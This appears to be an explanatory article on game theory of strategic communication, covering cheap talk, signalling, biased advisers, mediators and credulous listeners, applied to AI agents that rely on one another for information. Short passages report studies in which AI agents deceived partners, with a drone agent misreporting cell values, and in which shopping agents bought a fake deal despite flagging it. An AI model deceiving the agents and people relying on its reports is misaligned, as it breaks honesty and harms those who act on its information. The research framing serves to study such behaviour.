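# Trusting Information from Other AI Agents: Game-Theoretic Results on Honest, Biased and Hostile Sources

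## The game between a source and an agent that asks

Strategic communication is the part of game theory that studies situations where one party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two may want different outcomes. The informed party sends a message, and the other decides how much to believe and then acts. Philosophers, economists and biologists have built such models since about 1970, and the models also apply to software agents that ask one another for information.

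*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online marketplace in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, played both the sellers and the buyers. Each seller knew whether its product was of high or low quality. The buyers saw the advertised quality, the price and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller $4. Selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. A buyer's agent that asks about quality can therefore expect both honest and dishonest sellers to answer "high", and it has to work out how much to trust that answer.

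The simulation also had ratings, cheaper listings and sellers who chose what to produce. The basic game leaves these out. It has a single sale at a fixed price, and chance decides the quality.

### The pieces of the game

The seller's agent is the *source*, which has the information and sends a *message*. The buyer's agent is the *querying agent*, which asks, reads the message and then takes an *action*, here buying or walking away. Most papers call these two agents the sender and the receiver. The *state* is the fact that the querying agent needs but cannot observe, here the quality of the product. Each side's *payoff* is a number for how good the outcome is for that side. It depends on the state and the action, and in some versions of the game on the message as well.

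Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the order of play. The source learns the state and picks a message from an available set. The querying agent sees the message but not the state, and picks an action. Both sides then receive their payoffs and the game ends. Before the message arrives, the querying agent has a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states, and both sides know this prior. Afterwards it has a *posterior*, those probabilities revised in light of the message.

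Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. To get the posterior probability of a state, multiply its prior probability by the probability that the source sends this message in that state, then divide by the overall probability of the message. Suppose that 40% of products are good. Sellers of good products always claim "high". Half of the sellers with bad products claim it too, and the other half admit the truth. Then:

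P(good | "high") = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

Out of a hundred sellers, 40 make the claim truthfully and 30 make it falsely, so 40 claims in 70 are true.

If a good product is worth $4 more to the buyer than its price and a bad one $4 less, buying pays on average whenever the probability of a good product exceeds one half. Based on the prior alone, the buyer's agent should not buy, because it would lose an average of 80 cents. After the claim it should buy, for an average gain of about 57 cents. A claim can therefore be useful even when half of the sellers with a reason to lie do so.

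If every seller of a bad product also makes the claim, all hundred sellers say "high", 40 of them truthfully, and the posterior is 0.4, the same as the prior. A message is informative only to the extent that the source sends it more often in one state than in another. Confident wording adds no information unless the confidence also varies with the state.

### Where the two sides settle

The lying rate of one half was an assumption, but an actual source chooses its own rate based on how it expects the querying agent to respond. If the buyer's agent buys after hearing "high", a seller with a bad product earns $6 by saying "high" and nothing by telling the truth, so every such seller should say "high". But then the posterior drops back to 0.4, and the buyer's agent should stop buying.

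A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (from here on, an equilibrium) is a point at which this adjusting stops. In every state, the source sends only messages that are best for it, given how the querying agent will respond. After every message, the querying agent takes an action that is best for it, given its posterior. The posterior follows from the prior and the source's actual strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies. It doesn't apply to messages the source never sends, because their probability is zero and the rule would divide by zero. The definition lets the querying agent hold any belief after such a message, though theorists have proposed several further conditions to rule out the less plausible ones.

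Equilibria differ in how much the querying agent learns. In a *separating* equilibrium, the source sends a different message in each state, so the querying agent learns the true state. In a *pooling* equilibrium, the source sends the same message in every state, so the querying agent's posterior equals its prior. *Partly informative* equilibria fall between these two, in which some states share a message and others don't, or the source chooses its message at random in some states. In a *babbling* equilibrium, the messages are unrelated to the state and the querying agent ignores them, so it learns nothing whether the source repeats one message or chooses messages at random.

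The stripped-down market has no equilibrium in which talk affects what the buyer's agent does. A seller gains from a sale whatever the quality, so if one message led to more sales than another, every seller would send it. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives the general result that every equilibrium is uninformative when the source always wants the same action. The same holds when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. With a prior of 0.4, the buyer's agent never buys, so liars make no sales, but a seller with a good product also misses out on a $4 profit and the buyer on a $4 gain, because the seller cannot prove that the product is good.

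### Why babbling is always possible

*Cheap talk* means messages that bind nobody, cannot be verified and have no direct effect on either side's payoff. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the source sends noise and the querying agent ignores it, even when the two sides' interests are aligned. If the querying agent ignores all messages and takes the action that looks best on its prior, the source's payoff is the same whatever it sends, so it may as well send noise. If the source sends noise, every message leaves the posterior equal to the prior, so the querying agent is right to ignore it. Each side's behaviour is therefore a best reply to the other's.

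*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a hiring example. A firm must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff first and the firm's second, with two versions of the low-ability case.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
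| Low ability, interests agree | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low ability, interests conflict | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

When their interests agree, Sally can tell the truth, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. The firm believes her and gets 2 on average (1 half the time, 3 the other half). But babbling is also an equilibrium. If the firm ignores her, its best guess is the undemanding job, which gives it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. The firm's average therefore falls from 2 to 1.5, and Sally's falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

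Farrell and Rabin call this babbling equilibrium absurd, which is reasonable for people who share a language. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is a reason to expect the truthful equilibrium when both exist. This reasoning doesn't help in the conflict version, where low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and only 1 from the other. She now claims high ability as well, so the claim is uninformative. Changing one payoff is enough to prevent any communication. When the conflict is milder, some communication can survive. Crawford and Sobel (1982) found in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a source whose interests differ somewhat from the querying agent's can still report, in effect, which of several ranges the state falls in.

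### How messages get a meaning at all

Sally's words already had meanings, but the philosopher David Lewis asked in his book *Convention* (1969) how signs could acquire meanings in the first place. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts that Lewis was defending the idea of conventions of meaning against Quine's attack, and that he began with cases as simple as Paul Revere's lantern code: one lantern if the British came by land, two if by sea.

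The smallest Lewis game has two equally likely states, two messages and two actions. Each state has one correct action. If the querying agent takes it, both sides get 1; otherwise both get 0. Their interests align completely, but the messages have no meaning agreed in advance. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the two ways to coordinate perfectly, which Lewis called *signalling systems*. One pairs message 0 with state 0 and message 1 with state 1, and the other reverses the pairing. Both earn the full payoff, and nothing in the messages favours either system. Two lanterns mean "by sea" because the man in the tower hangs two when he sees ships and the rider acts accordingly. In the hiring example, Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm knew the code. A message can be false only relative to such a code, so a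 liar depends on other sources having used it honestly.

Communication can fail even in this game, where the source and the querying agent have the same interests. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes pooling equilibria, in which the source sends the same message in both states and the querying agent always takes the action that suits the more probable one. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the messages carry no information and the querying agent ignores them. The loss depends on the prior probabilities of the states. If the states are equally likely, the querying agent is right half the time. If one state has a probability of 0.9, the agent is right 90% of the time without any information, so the two sides have little to gain from developing a code.

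With three states, there are also partly informative equilibria. In one of Skyrms's examples, the source uses one message for state 1 and another for both state 2 and state 3, and the querying agent treats the ambiguous message as meaning state 3. If the states are equally likely, the agent acts correctly two times in three, compared with one in three under pooling and every time under a signalling system. Skyrms also notes that only the signalling systems are *strict*, meaning that either side does worse by departing from them on its own. Pooling is less secure because a side can depart from it without doing worse, though a population can still get stuck in it.

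### What can keep a message honest

A source that shares the asking agent's interests will be honest without outside help. When their interests differ, the models fall into four main settings, depending on what else constrains the message. In cheap talk nothing else does, so the seller's agent can type "high quality" whether or not it is true. In costly signalling, how hard or expensive the message is to send depends on the truth. A warranty, for example, costs less to offer on a product that rarely breaks, and in the best-known model, Michael Spence's, able workers find education easier to acquire than less able ones. With verifiable evidence, the source can withhold what it knows, such as a laboratory report, but cannot lie about it or forge it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. With commitment, the source binds itself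 to a reporting rule before it learns the state, for example by publishing a test procedure and promising to release every result. Bayesian persuasion is the theory of which rule serves the source best.

Actual exchanges often mix these kinds of message. A seller's agent may talk freely about a product that also carries a warranty and a certificate that can't be forged. The querying agent should give the talk, the warranty and the certificate very different weights.

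### Why AI agents face this problem

For a long time, much of the research on communicating machines assumed that the machines shared the same goals. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued that research on shared goals would not be enough, because AI agents would act for people and firms whose interests partly conflict. Like the models above, the paper distinguishes cases by how closely the agents' interests align. Under pure common interest, agents mainly need enough shared background to understand each other. Under mixed motives, they have an incentive to deceive and so risk being deceived. Under pure conflict, communication is pointless, because if one side benefits from the other hearing a message, the other is better off not hearing it. The researchers expected cheap talk to work better as preferences come closer together, and costly signals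 to help in some cases where cheap talk fails.

Even a small conflict of interest can be enough for a source to give false reports. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents play exploration drones on a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone saw the whole map and relayed the values of the target cells to the other, which could not check them. Each drone's primary goal was the team's total score, and its secondary goal was its own score. Across eight runs, the relaying drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports (56%), and every run included false reports.

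That count includes any mismatch with the true value, and all eight runs used the same incentives, so the count alone can't be used to distinguish lies from copying errors. The pattern of the errors is more informative. The most common errors were reporting 2 as 1 and 1 as 2, which made the best cells look mediocre and the mediocre ones look best. In the run that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, the second drone went to the cells with inflated values and left the valuable ones to the agent that had misreported them.

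Querying agents can be too ready to believe their sources. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a November 2026 test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for presents among ten listings. One listing was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the usual one. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it 60% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22% of the time. Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. The source was a static listing rather than a strategic agent, which should make the problem easier.

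## How much costless messages can convey when interests differ

In the hiring example, changing one payoff ended all communication, but conflicts of interest usually vary in degree. A contractor's agent that reports what a job should cost may want the client to budget slightly too much, but not far too much. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a single number measures the conflict, and the simplest version, the uniform-quadratic case, can be solved by hand.

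The state ω is a number between 0 and 1, here the right budget, and every value is equally likely. The querying agent's action a is the budget it sets. It wants a to equal ω, while the source wants ω + b, where b is the source's *bias*. Each side loses the square of its distance from what it wants:

Querying agent's payoff = −(a − ω)²

Source's payoff = −(a − ω − b)²

With losses of this kind, the querying agent's best action after any message is the average of the states that could have produced it, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

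### Why exact reports unravel

If b is 0.12 and the client's agent believes every report, the contractor's agent reports 0.62 when the right budget is 0.50. A client's agent that expects this subtracts 0.12 from every report, so the contractor's agent reports 0.74 instead. The padding and the discount keep growing until the reports reach the top of the scale, where different states start to produce the same number.

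A cleverer code can't make the messages reveal every state exactly, because some message would then lead to an action of 0.62, and the source would send that message when the state was 0.50. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Truthful AI Advisors* that language models in the source's role tend to report the state plus their bias. If the querying agent subtracts that bias, the models have a reason to add more.

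Vaguer reports can remain credible because they rule out small exaggerations. If the only messages in use are "low" and "high", a source that wants a slightly bigger budget has to choose between one that is a bit too small and one that may be far too big.

### Intervals that grow by 4b

Let the source report only which interval the state lies in, with boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. The querying agent's best reply is the midpoint of the interval it hears. At the boundary t_j, the source must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above. If it strictly preferred the upper one, it would also prefer it in states just under the boundary, and there it would misreport. So its ideal action at the boundary, t_j + b, lies exactly halfway between the two midpoints:

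t_j + b = ½ × [(t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

(t_{j+1} − t_j) = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, because the upper midpoint has to be far enough away to deter a source with an upward bias from exaggerating. Reports are therefore precise at the low end, where the source is speaking against its bias, and vague at the high end.

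The intervals also have to fit on the scale. If the first has length ℓ, then N of them add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest such N is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 this gives 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium of the game has this interval form, so no ingenuity with words gets more through in a single message.

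With b = 0.12, the intervals are 0.26 and 0.74 long, and the querying agent chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". At the boundary, the source wants 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, which is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63. The querying agent's expected squared error is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, about 0.035. Without a message, it would always choose 0.50 and its expected squared error would be 1/12, about 0.083, so a one-bit message from a biased source removes more than half of the error.

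With b = 0.08 a third interval fits, but only just. The lengths are about 0.013, 0.333 and 0.653, and the error is 0.0263. Two intervals would have given 0.0272, so the extra one adds very little. In general, the error with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what N equal intervals would cost, and the second is the price of their being unequal.

The source's messages can divide the states into two intervals only if its bias b is below 1/4. At b = 1/4 the lower interval shrinks to nothing, and at that bias or any larger one the source conveys nothing. This is because a source with b = 1/4 wants an action of 0.25 in state 0. A querying agent that knew the state would choose 0, and one that knew nothing would choose 0.50. Both are equally far from 0.25, so they are equally bad for the source. With any larger bias, the source prefers an uninformed agent even in its lowest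 state.

This also hurts the source, whose expected loss in any equilibrium equals the querying agent's expected error plus b². If a source with a bias of 0.25 could bind itself to honesty before learning the state, both sides would be better off by 1/12. Without a binding commitment, the querying agent has no reason to believe a promise of honesty.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Costless messages are worthless when the source's payoff is always the negative of the querying agent's. To prove this, let V be the querying agent's expected payoff from the action that is best given only the prior.

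The querying agent can get V, the value of not asking, against any source by ignoring every message, so it gets at least V in equilibrium. The source can send the same message in every state. That message carries no information, so the querying agent can get no more than V by responding to it, and the source gets at least −V. The source must therefore get at least −V in equilibrium too. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the querying agent then gets at most V, and so exactly V. The proof does not depend on the number of states, the actions or the size of the stakes.

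This result requires exactly opposed payoffs. According to the MIT lecture slides, it doesn't extend to two sides that merely rank the actions in opposite orders. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) studied a source that first publicly chooses what to investigate and then talks freely about what it found. Whether such talk can inform depends more on how the two sides' payoffs vary with the state than on whether they agree about which action is better.

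### Which equilibrium to expect

When b is 0.08 the game has an equilibrium with three intervals, another with two, and babbling. Their expected errors are 0.0263, 0.0272 and 0.0833, so it matters a good deal whether two agents end up talking or babbling. (A corrigendum of 2021 concerns Crawford and Sobel's general proof that such equilibria exist. The uniform-quadratic case doesn't rest on it, because anyone can check the intervals above directly.)

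Crawford and Sobel argue for the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it before the source learns the state. But the source sends its message after learning the state, when it may prefer a less informative equilibrium. For example, with b = 0.12 and a state of 0.40, the source wants an action of 0.52. It therefore prefers babbling, which leads to an action of 0.50, to the two-interval equilibrium, which leads to 0.63.

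*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives a better argument. Its condition, "no incentive to separate", requires only that a source in the lowest state not prefer revealing that state to accepting the equilibrium action. With b = 0.08 and a lowest state of 0, the source wants an action of 0.08. Revealing the state would lead to an action of 0, which misses by 0.08, so an equilibrium passes if its action misses by no more than that. Babbling leads to 0.50 and fails badly. The two-interval equilibrium leads to 0.17, misses by 0.09 and fails narrowly. The three-interval equilibrium leads to about 0.007, misses by about 0.073 and passes. The paper shows that, under a common regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most actions passes.

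The lowest state gets this special treatment because a claim to be at the very bottom is the one claim that a source with an upward bias has little reason to fake. The most informative equilibria are also the ones that survive when small, realistic frictions are added to the model and then shrunk to zero. These frictions can be a small penalty for lying, or a few sources that are always honest and a few querying agents that always believe what they are told. This second argument requires messages to have literal meanings, as they do when agents write in English.

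Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, used a different method to arrive at a single informative equilibrium. They required the sender to use higher messages for higher states and the receiver to answer higher messages with higher actions, then let each side repeatedly adjust to the other's last strategy. Under the regularity condition, this process converges to that equilibrium. Algorithms that learn by trial and error start without this ordering, so the result doesn't establish what they will do.

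### Letting some messages go astray

Errors in the channel can increase how much information messages convey. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) let a random message replace the source's own with some small probability, and the querying agent cannot tell when this has happened. When the source's bias is b = 0.10 and the channel is perfect, the best equilibrium splits the scale at 0.30 and the expected error is 37/1200, or 0.0308. With an error rate of 1 in 126, one equilibrium splits the scale at 0.04 and 0.32, and the expected error falls to 0.0300.

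In this equilibrium the source reserves one message for states in the middle interval and another for states in the top one. When the state is in the lowest interval, it picks at random from all other messages. The set of possible messages is continuous, so an error has zero probability of producing a reserved message. The querying agent can therefore infer from a reserved message which interval the state is in, and it chooses 0.18 for the middle interval or 0.66 for the top one. Any other message has a 5/6 probability of being sent because the state is in the lowest interval, where the average state is 0.02, and a 1/6 probability of being an error, in which case the average state is 0.50. The querying agent chooses the weighted average, (5 × 0.02 + 0.50)/6 = 0.10.

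The querying agent's hedge sustains the equilibrium. Because the agent pulls its action up towards the middle, an upward-biased source loses less by admitting to a low state. At the boundary of 0.04 the source wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.10 and 0.18, so it is indifferent between them. On a perfect channel the low message would lead to 0.02 instead of 0.10, the source would much prefer 0.18, and the lowest interval would collapse.

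The finer intervals alone would cut the error by 0.0028. The lost information adds back 0.0004, and the hedging, which is a mistake whenever the message was genuine, adds back another 0.0015, so the net gain here is small, about 0.0009. The gain matters more when b is between 1/4 and 1/2, where a perfect channel conveys nothing and any error rate allows some communication.

Lost messages can have the same effect. The source stays silent when the state is low, and the querying agent cannot tell this silence from a dropped message. The scheme fails if there are delivery receipts. It also requires both agents to share an unusual code, which is hard to arrange between strangers. Noise doesn't help when interests agree, because honest messages would get through without it and errors only destroy some of them.

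### Putting someone in between

A mediator can supply the noise on purpose. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) analyses a version in which the source reports privately to a trusted third party, which then recommends an action that the querying agent is free to reject. The mediator helps by adding randomness that the source doesn't control. Only passing reports on, or only blurring them, would be useless, because the source could do that itself. With b = 0.10, the best mediator recommends 0.10, 0.18 or 0.66 depending on the reported interval, except that once in 126 times it recommends 0.10 regardless of the report. This reproduces the noisy equilibrium, and the paper proves that the lowest error any mediator can reach is b(1 − b)/3.

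For b up to 1/8, two rounds of plain conversation do as well as the best mediator. In Krishna and Morgan's scheme, the source first says whether the state is above some threshold, while both agents send random messages that together act as a coin toss neither can rig. If the state is high, the coin toss decides whether the source says more. For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no finite conversation matches the best mediator. Larger groups can often replace a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, but a general guarantee requires four agents, even if no two collude, according to *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023).

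Goltsman and colleagues also considered a querying agent that commits in advance to a rule for acting. The best rule lets the source choose any action up to 1 − b. The table compares the querying agent's expected squared error under the three arrangements.

| Bias | One direct message | Best mediator | Source decides, up to a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0057 |
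| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

When the source's bias b is small, the querying agent does much better by letting the source decide than by asking it for advice. A source that decides for itself is off by b, a loss of b², while a source that only advises has to be vague, which leads to a far larger loss. Delegation works only if the querying agent keeps its promise not to overrule the source. When a source with a bias of 0.12 picks 0.62, the querying agent knows that the state is 0.50 and would rather choose that. At a bias of 1/2 or more, none of these arrangements beats ignoring the source.

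### A source that wants the same thing in every state

The contractor's agent wanted a bigger budget when the job was bigger. Many sources want the same action whatever the truth is, such as a salesperson who wants a sale or a lobbyist who wants a bill passed. In the market described earlier, such a seller could not influence the buyer's agent at all. In other settings, however, a source that always wants the same action can sometimes convey information.

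*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) starts from the constraint this seller faced. If a source's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, every message the source uses must give it the same payoff. Such a source can therefore inform the receiver only where two different receiver beliefs leave the source equally well off.

In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if it is at least 75% likely to be good. Fully honest advice would fail, because if the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. But the think tank could recommend reform 2 whenever it is good and one third of the time when it isn't. That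 recommendation is then right exactly 75% of the time, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent between following it and passing neither reform. If the lawmaker follows it half the time, it is worth an average of 1 to the think tank. A recommendation of reform 1 is always right, so the lawmaker always follows it, and the think tank again gets 1. Since both recommendations are worth the same to the think tank, it gains nothing by recommending reform 2 more often.

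The think tank makes itself believable by making the message it would most like to send, "pass reform 2", less reliable. That message leaves the lawmaker no better off than doing nothing, so the lawmaker gains only when the think tank recommends its second choice, which happens one time in three. Without any talk, the lawmaker would do nothing and the think tank would get 0.

Lipnowski and Ravid turned this into a general test. For any payoff higher than the source would get by staying silent, some equilibrium gives it that payoff if and only if there is a way of releasing information under which every message would give it at least that much. With only one reform to consider, the think tank fails this test, so it can't do better than stay silent.

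Such talk is usually inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. Full honesty would give the think tank 1.5 on average and the lawmaker the right reform every time, so both would prefer it. According to *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025), cheap talk from a source of this kind is efficient only when the source gets its favourite action for certain.

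Comparisons are a less wasteful way to inform. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, consider a seller with two products whose qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a buyer whose alternative is worth a random amount on the same scale. With no information, each product's expected quality and the chance of a sale are both 1/2. If the seller says which product is better, that product's expected quality and the chance of a sale both rise to 2/3. The seller has no reason to lie, because praising one product lowers the buyer's estimate of the other, and the seller's expected profit is the same whichever product it praises.

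The two subjects don't have to matter equally to the source. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that some comparative statement is credible whenever the state has at least two dimensions and the source's preferences are known and don't depend on the state. In one of their examples, a news network wants its audience to think two scandals are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If the audience took the network's word for which was worse, the network would always name the first. The audience can correct for this by revising its estimate of the second scandal more than its estimate of the first. If the two scandals' seriousness is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, naming the first moves the audience's estimates from 0.50 each to about 0.56 for the first and 0.26 for the second, while naming the second moves them to about 0.44 and 0.74. Because the network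 gives the first scandal four times the weight, it values both outcomes equally and gains nothing by lying.

The requirement that the source's preferences not depend on the state can easily fail. Suppose the seller in the earlier market had two products at the same price, each good with probability 0.4. At least one of them is good with probability 0.64. If the seller earned the same on either product, it could recommend the better one, and the buyer's agent should buy it. But in that market the seller earned $6 on a bad product and $4 on a good one. A seller with one of each would recommend the bad one, so the buyer's agent would again buy nothing.

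A source does not always gain from being believed. In an auction where bidders value different features of an object, a seller who says which feature is stronger helps the bidders who care about that feature but reduces competition. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's uniform example, revealing the stronger feature lowers the seller's expected revenue with two bidders, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it with four or more.

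All of this assumes that the querying agent knows what the source wants. An audience that thought the network was impartial would believe "the first scandal is worse", so the network would say it every time. But Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a source with the expected motives can still inform if other motives are unlikely enough. A shopping agent that doesn't know which listings pay a commission may be far too uncertain about motives for this result to apply.

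## How asking can leave an agent worse off

In the equilibria described so far, the querying agent never did worse by listening than by deciding alone, even when the source was biased. This holds for any agent that knows how its source behaves, can ignore the answer, gives up nothing to get it, and has nobody else reacting to its question. Asking can leave the agent worse off when one of these conditions fails.

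### Why a free answer can't hurt an agent that decides alone

Game Theory 101, an online course, credits the result to the statistician David Blackwell. Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 proof, although *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Let a₀ be the action the agent would take without asking, and let u(a, ω) be its payoff from action a in state ω. After hearing a message m, the agent takes whichever action now looks best. Since a₀ is still available, the agent expects at least as much as a₀ would give it:

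max over a of E[u(a, ω) | m] ≥ E[u(a₀, ω) | m]

Multiplying both sides by the probability of m and summing over all messages gives the expected payoff from asking on the left. The right side becomes E[u(a₀, ω)], the expected payoff from not asking, because the posteriors average out to the prior. Asking is strictly better if some possible message would make the agent prefer a different action.

Asking can help even when the source isn't always honest. In the market where 40% of products are good and half of the sellers with bad products lie, the buyer's agent buys from 70 of every 100 sellers. It gains $4 on each of the 40 good products and loses $4 on each of the 30 bad ones, so asking gains it an average of 40 cents per seller. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended Good's result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything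 certain.

Good's theorem is about the payoff the agent expects, which matches its actual average payoff only if the agent's probabilities are right. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions, because the proof's assumptions can fail.

### Trusting a source too much

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent picks a number and loses the square of its distance from the state. Without asking, it picks ½ and loses ¼. Now let it ask a source whose reports it treats as correct with probability p, where p is more than ½. It picks p after the report "1" and 1 − p after "0", so it misses by 1 − p when the report is right and by p when it is wrong. If the source's true accuracy is q, the average loss is

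q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

Asking does harm when this exceeds ¼, which means that p² − ¼ > q(2p − 1). The left side equals (p − ½)(p + ½) and the right side equals 2q(p − ½). Dividing both by p − ½ gives

q < (p + ½)/2

An agent that assumes its source is 95% accurate breaks even if the source's true accuracy is 1.45/2, or 72.5%. A source that is right 70% of the time is much better than a coin toss, but asking it leaves this agent worse off than not asking.

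| Accuracy the agent assumes | Break-even true accuracy | Average loss if the true accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.2400 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.2800 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 0.3625 |
| 100% | 75% | 0.4000 |

The break-even point is always halfway between the assumed accuracy and ½. This follows from writing the loss as q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where the first term is the loss of an agent that knows the true accuracy and the second is the loss added by misjudging it. An agent that knows the true accuracy gains (q − ½)² by asking, so misjudgment makes asking harmful once p is further from q than ½ is. Too little trust can't make asking harmful, because if p lies between ½ and q, the agent wastes some of the information but still gains by asking.

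The formula depends on squared losses, which penalise every degree of misplaced confidence. In a yes-or-no decision, a moderate mistake may do no harm. A buyer's agent that assumes half of the sellers with bad products lie will buy whenever it hears "high". It makes money as long as the true lying rate is below two thirds, but loses an average of 80 cents per seller if every seller with a bad product lies.

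If an agent thinks its source is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate, it should treat a single report as 70% accurate. But an agent may have no basis for weighing the possibilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to agents whose beliefs are imprecise. Suppose an agent knows only that the source's accuracy is between 30% and 90%, and it judges every bet by the least favourable probability. It is offered a bet that wins $1.20 if the state is 1 and loses $1 if the state is 0. Before asking, the probability of state 1 is ½, so the bet is worth 10 cents. After the report "1", that probability could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, and after "0" anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7. The agent therefore turns the bet down whichever report it gets, so by its own standard it would have done better not to ask.

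### Who pays for credulity

Some querying agents believe a source more readily than others, as the shopping test with the fake listing showed. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models lies told to a mixture of rational and less sophisticated opponents, starting from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In some of the leading cases, the rational players exploit the others and are never fooled themselves.

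Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, worked out what happens when the lie is about a state and not a plan. A source with bias b addresses many agents at once and cares about their average action. A share c of them are credulous and take every report literally. The others are sceptical and know the source's strategy. If the state has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which the source reports

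ω + b/c

The sceptical agents subtract b/c from the report and choose ω, while the credulous ones choose ω + b/c. The average action is (1 − c)ω + c(ω + b/c) = ω + b. This is what the source wants, so it has no reason to report anything else.

For example, a contractor's agent tells many clients what the same standard job should cost. The right budget is $50,000, but the contractor wants the average client to set aside $56,000. If a quarter of the clients' agents are credulous, the contractor's agent reports $74,000. The credulous clients then budget $24,000 too much, and the sceptical ones budget the right amount. If only one client in ten is credulous, the report rises to $110,000. The total excess is the same but falls on fewer clients, so the total harm is greater if harm grows with the square of each client's error.

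The sceptical clients benefit from the credulous ones. If every client were sceptical, no number would in itself be better or worse for the source to send, and the source could convey only an interval containing the state. Because credulous clients act on the literal number, the source cares which number it sends, and the sceptics can work backwards from it to the exact state.

The same formula applies when the source faces one agent that is credulous with probability c, though the source no longer gets its ideal action. With c at one quarter, a sceptical client budgets $6,000 less than the contractor wants and a credulous client $18,000 more. A higher report would move the sceptical client's budget closer to the contractor's ideal and the credulous client's further away. These effects cancel because the credulous client's budget is three times as far from the ideal, but the client is only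 a third as likely to be credulous as sceptical. Kartik and colleagues note that the formula applies even if the agent is not credulous, as long as the source thinks it might be.

When the scale has a maximum, a source can't always inflate its report. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found an equilibrium for this case in which the source reveals low states exactly but gives only intervals for high ones. The range of states it reveals exactly shrinks as credulous agents become rarer, so teaching agents to be sceptical can reduce the information that everyone gets. Reducing the source's bias doesn't have this side effect, but a source that profits from credulous agents may not do so voluntarily. Kartik and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for forcing banks to separate their stock research from their investment banking.

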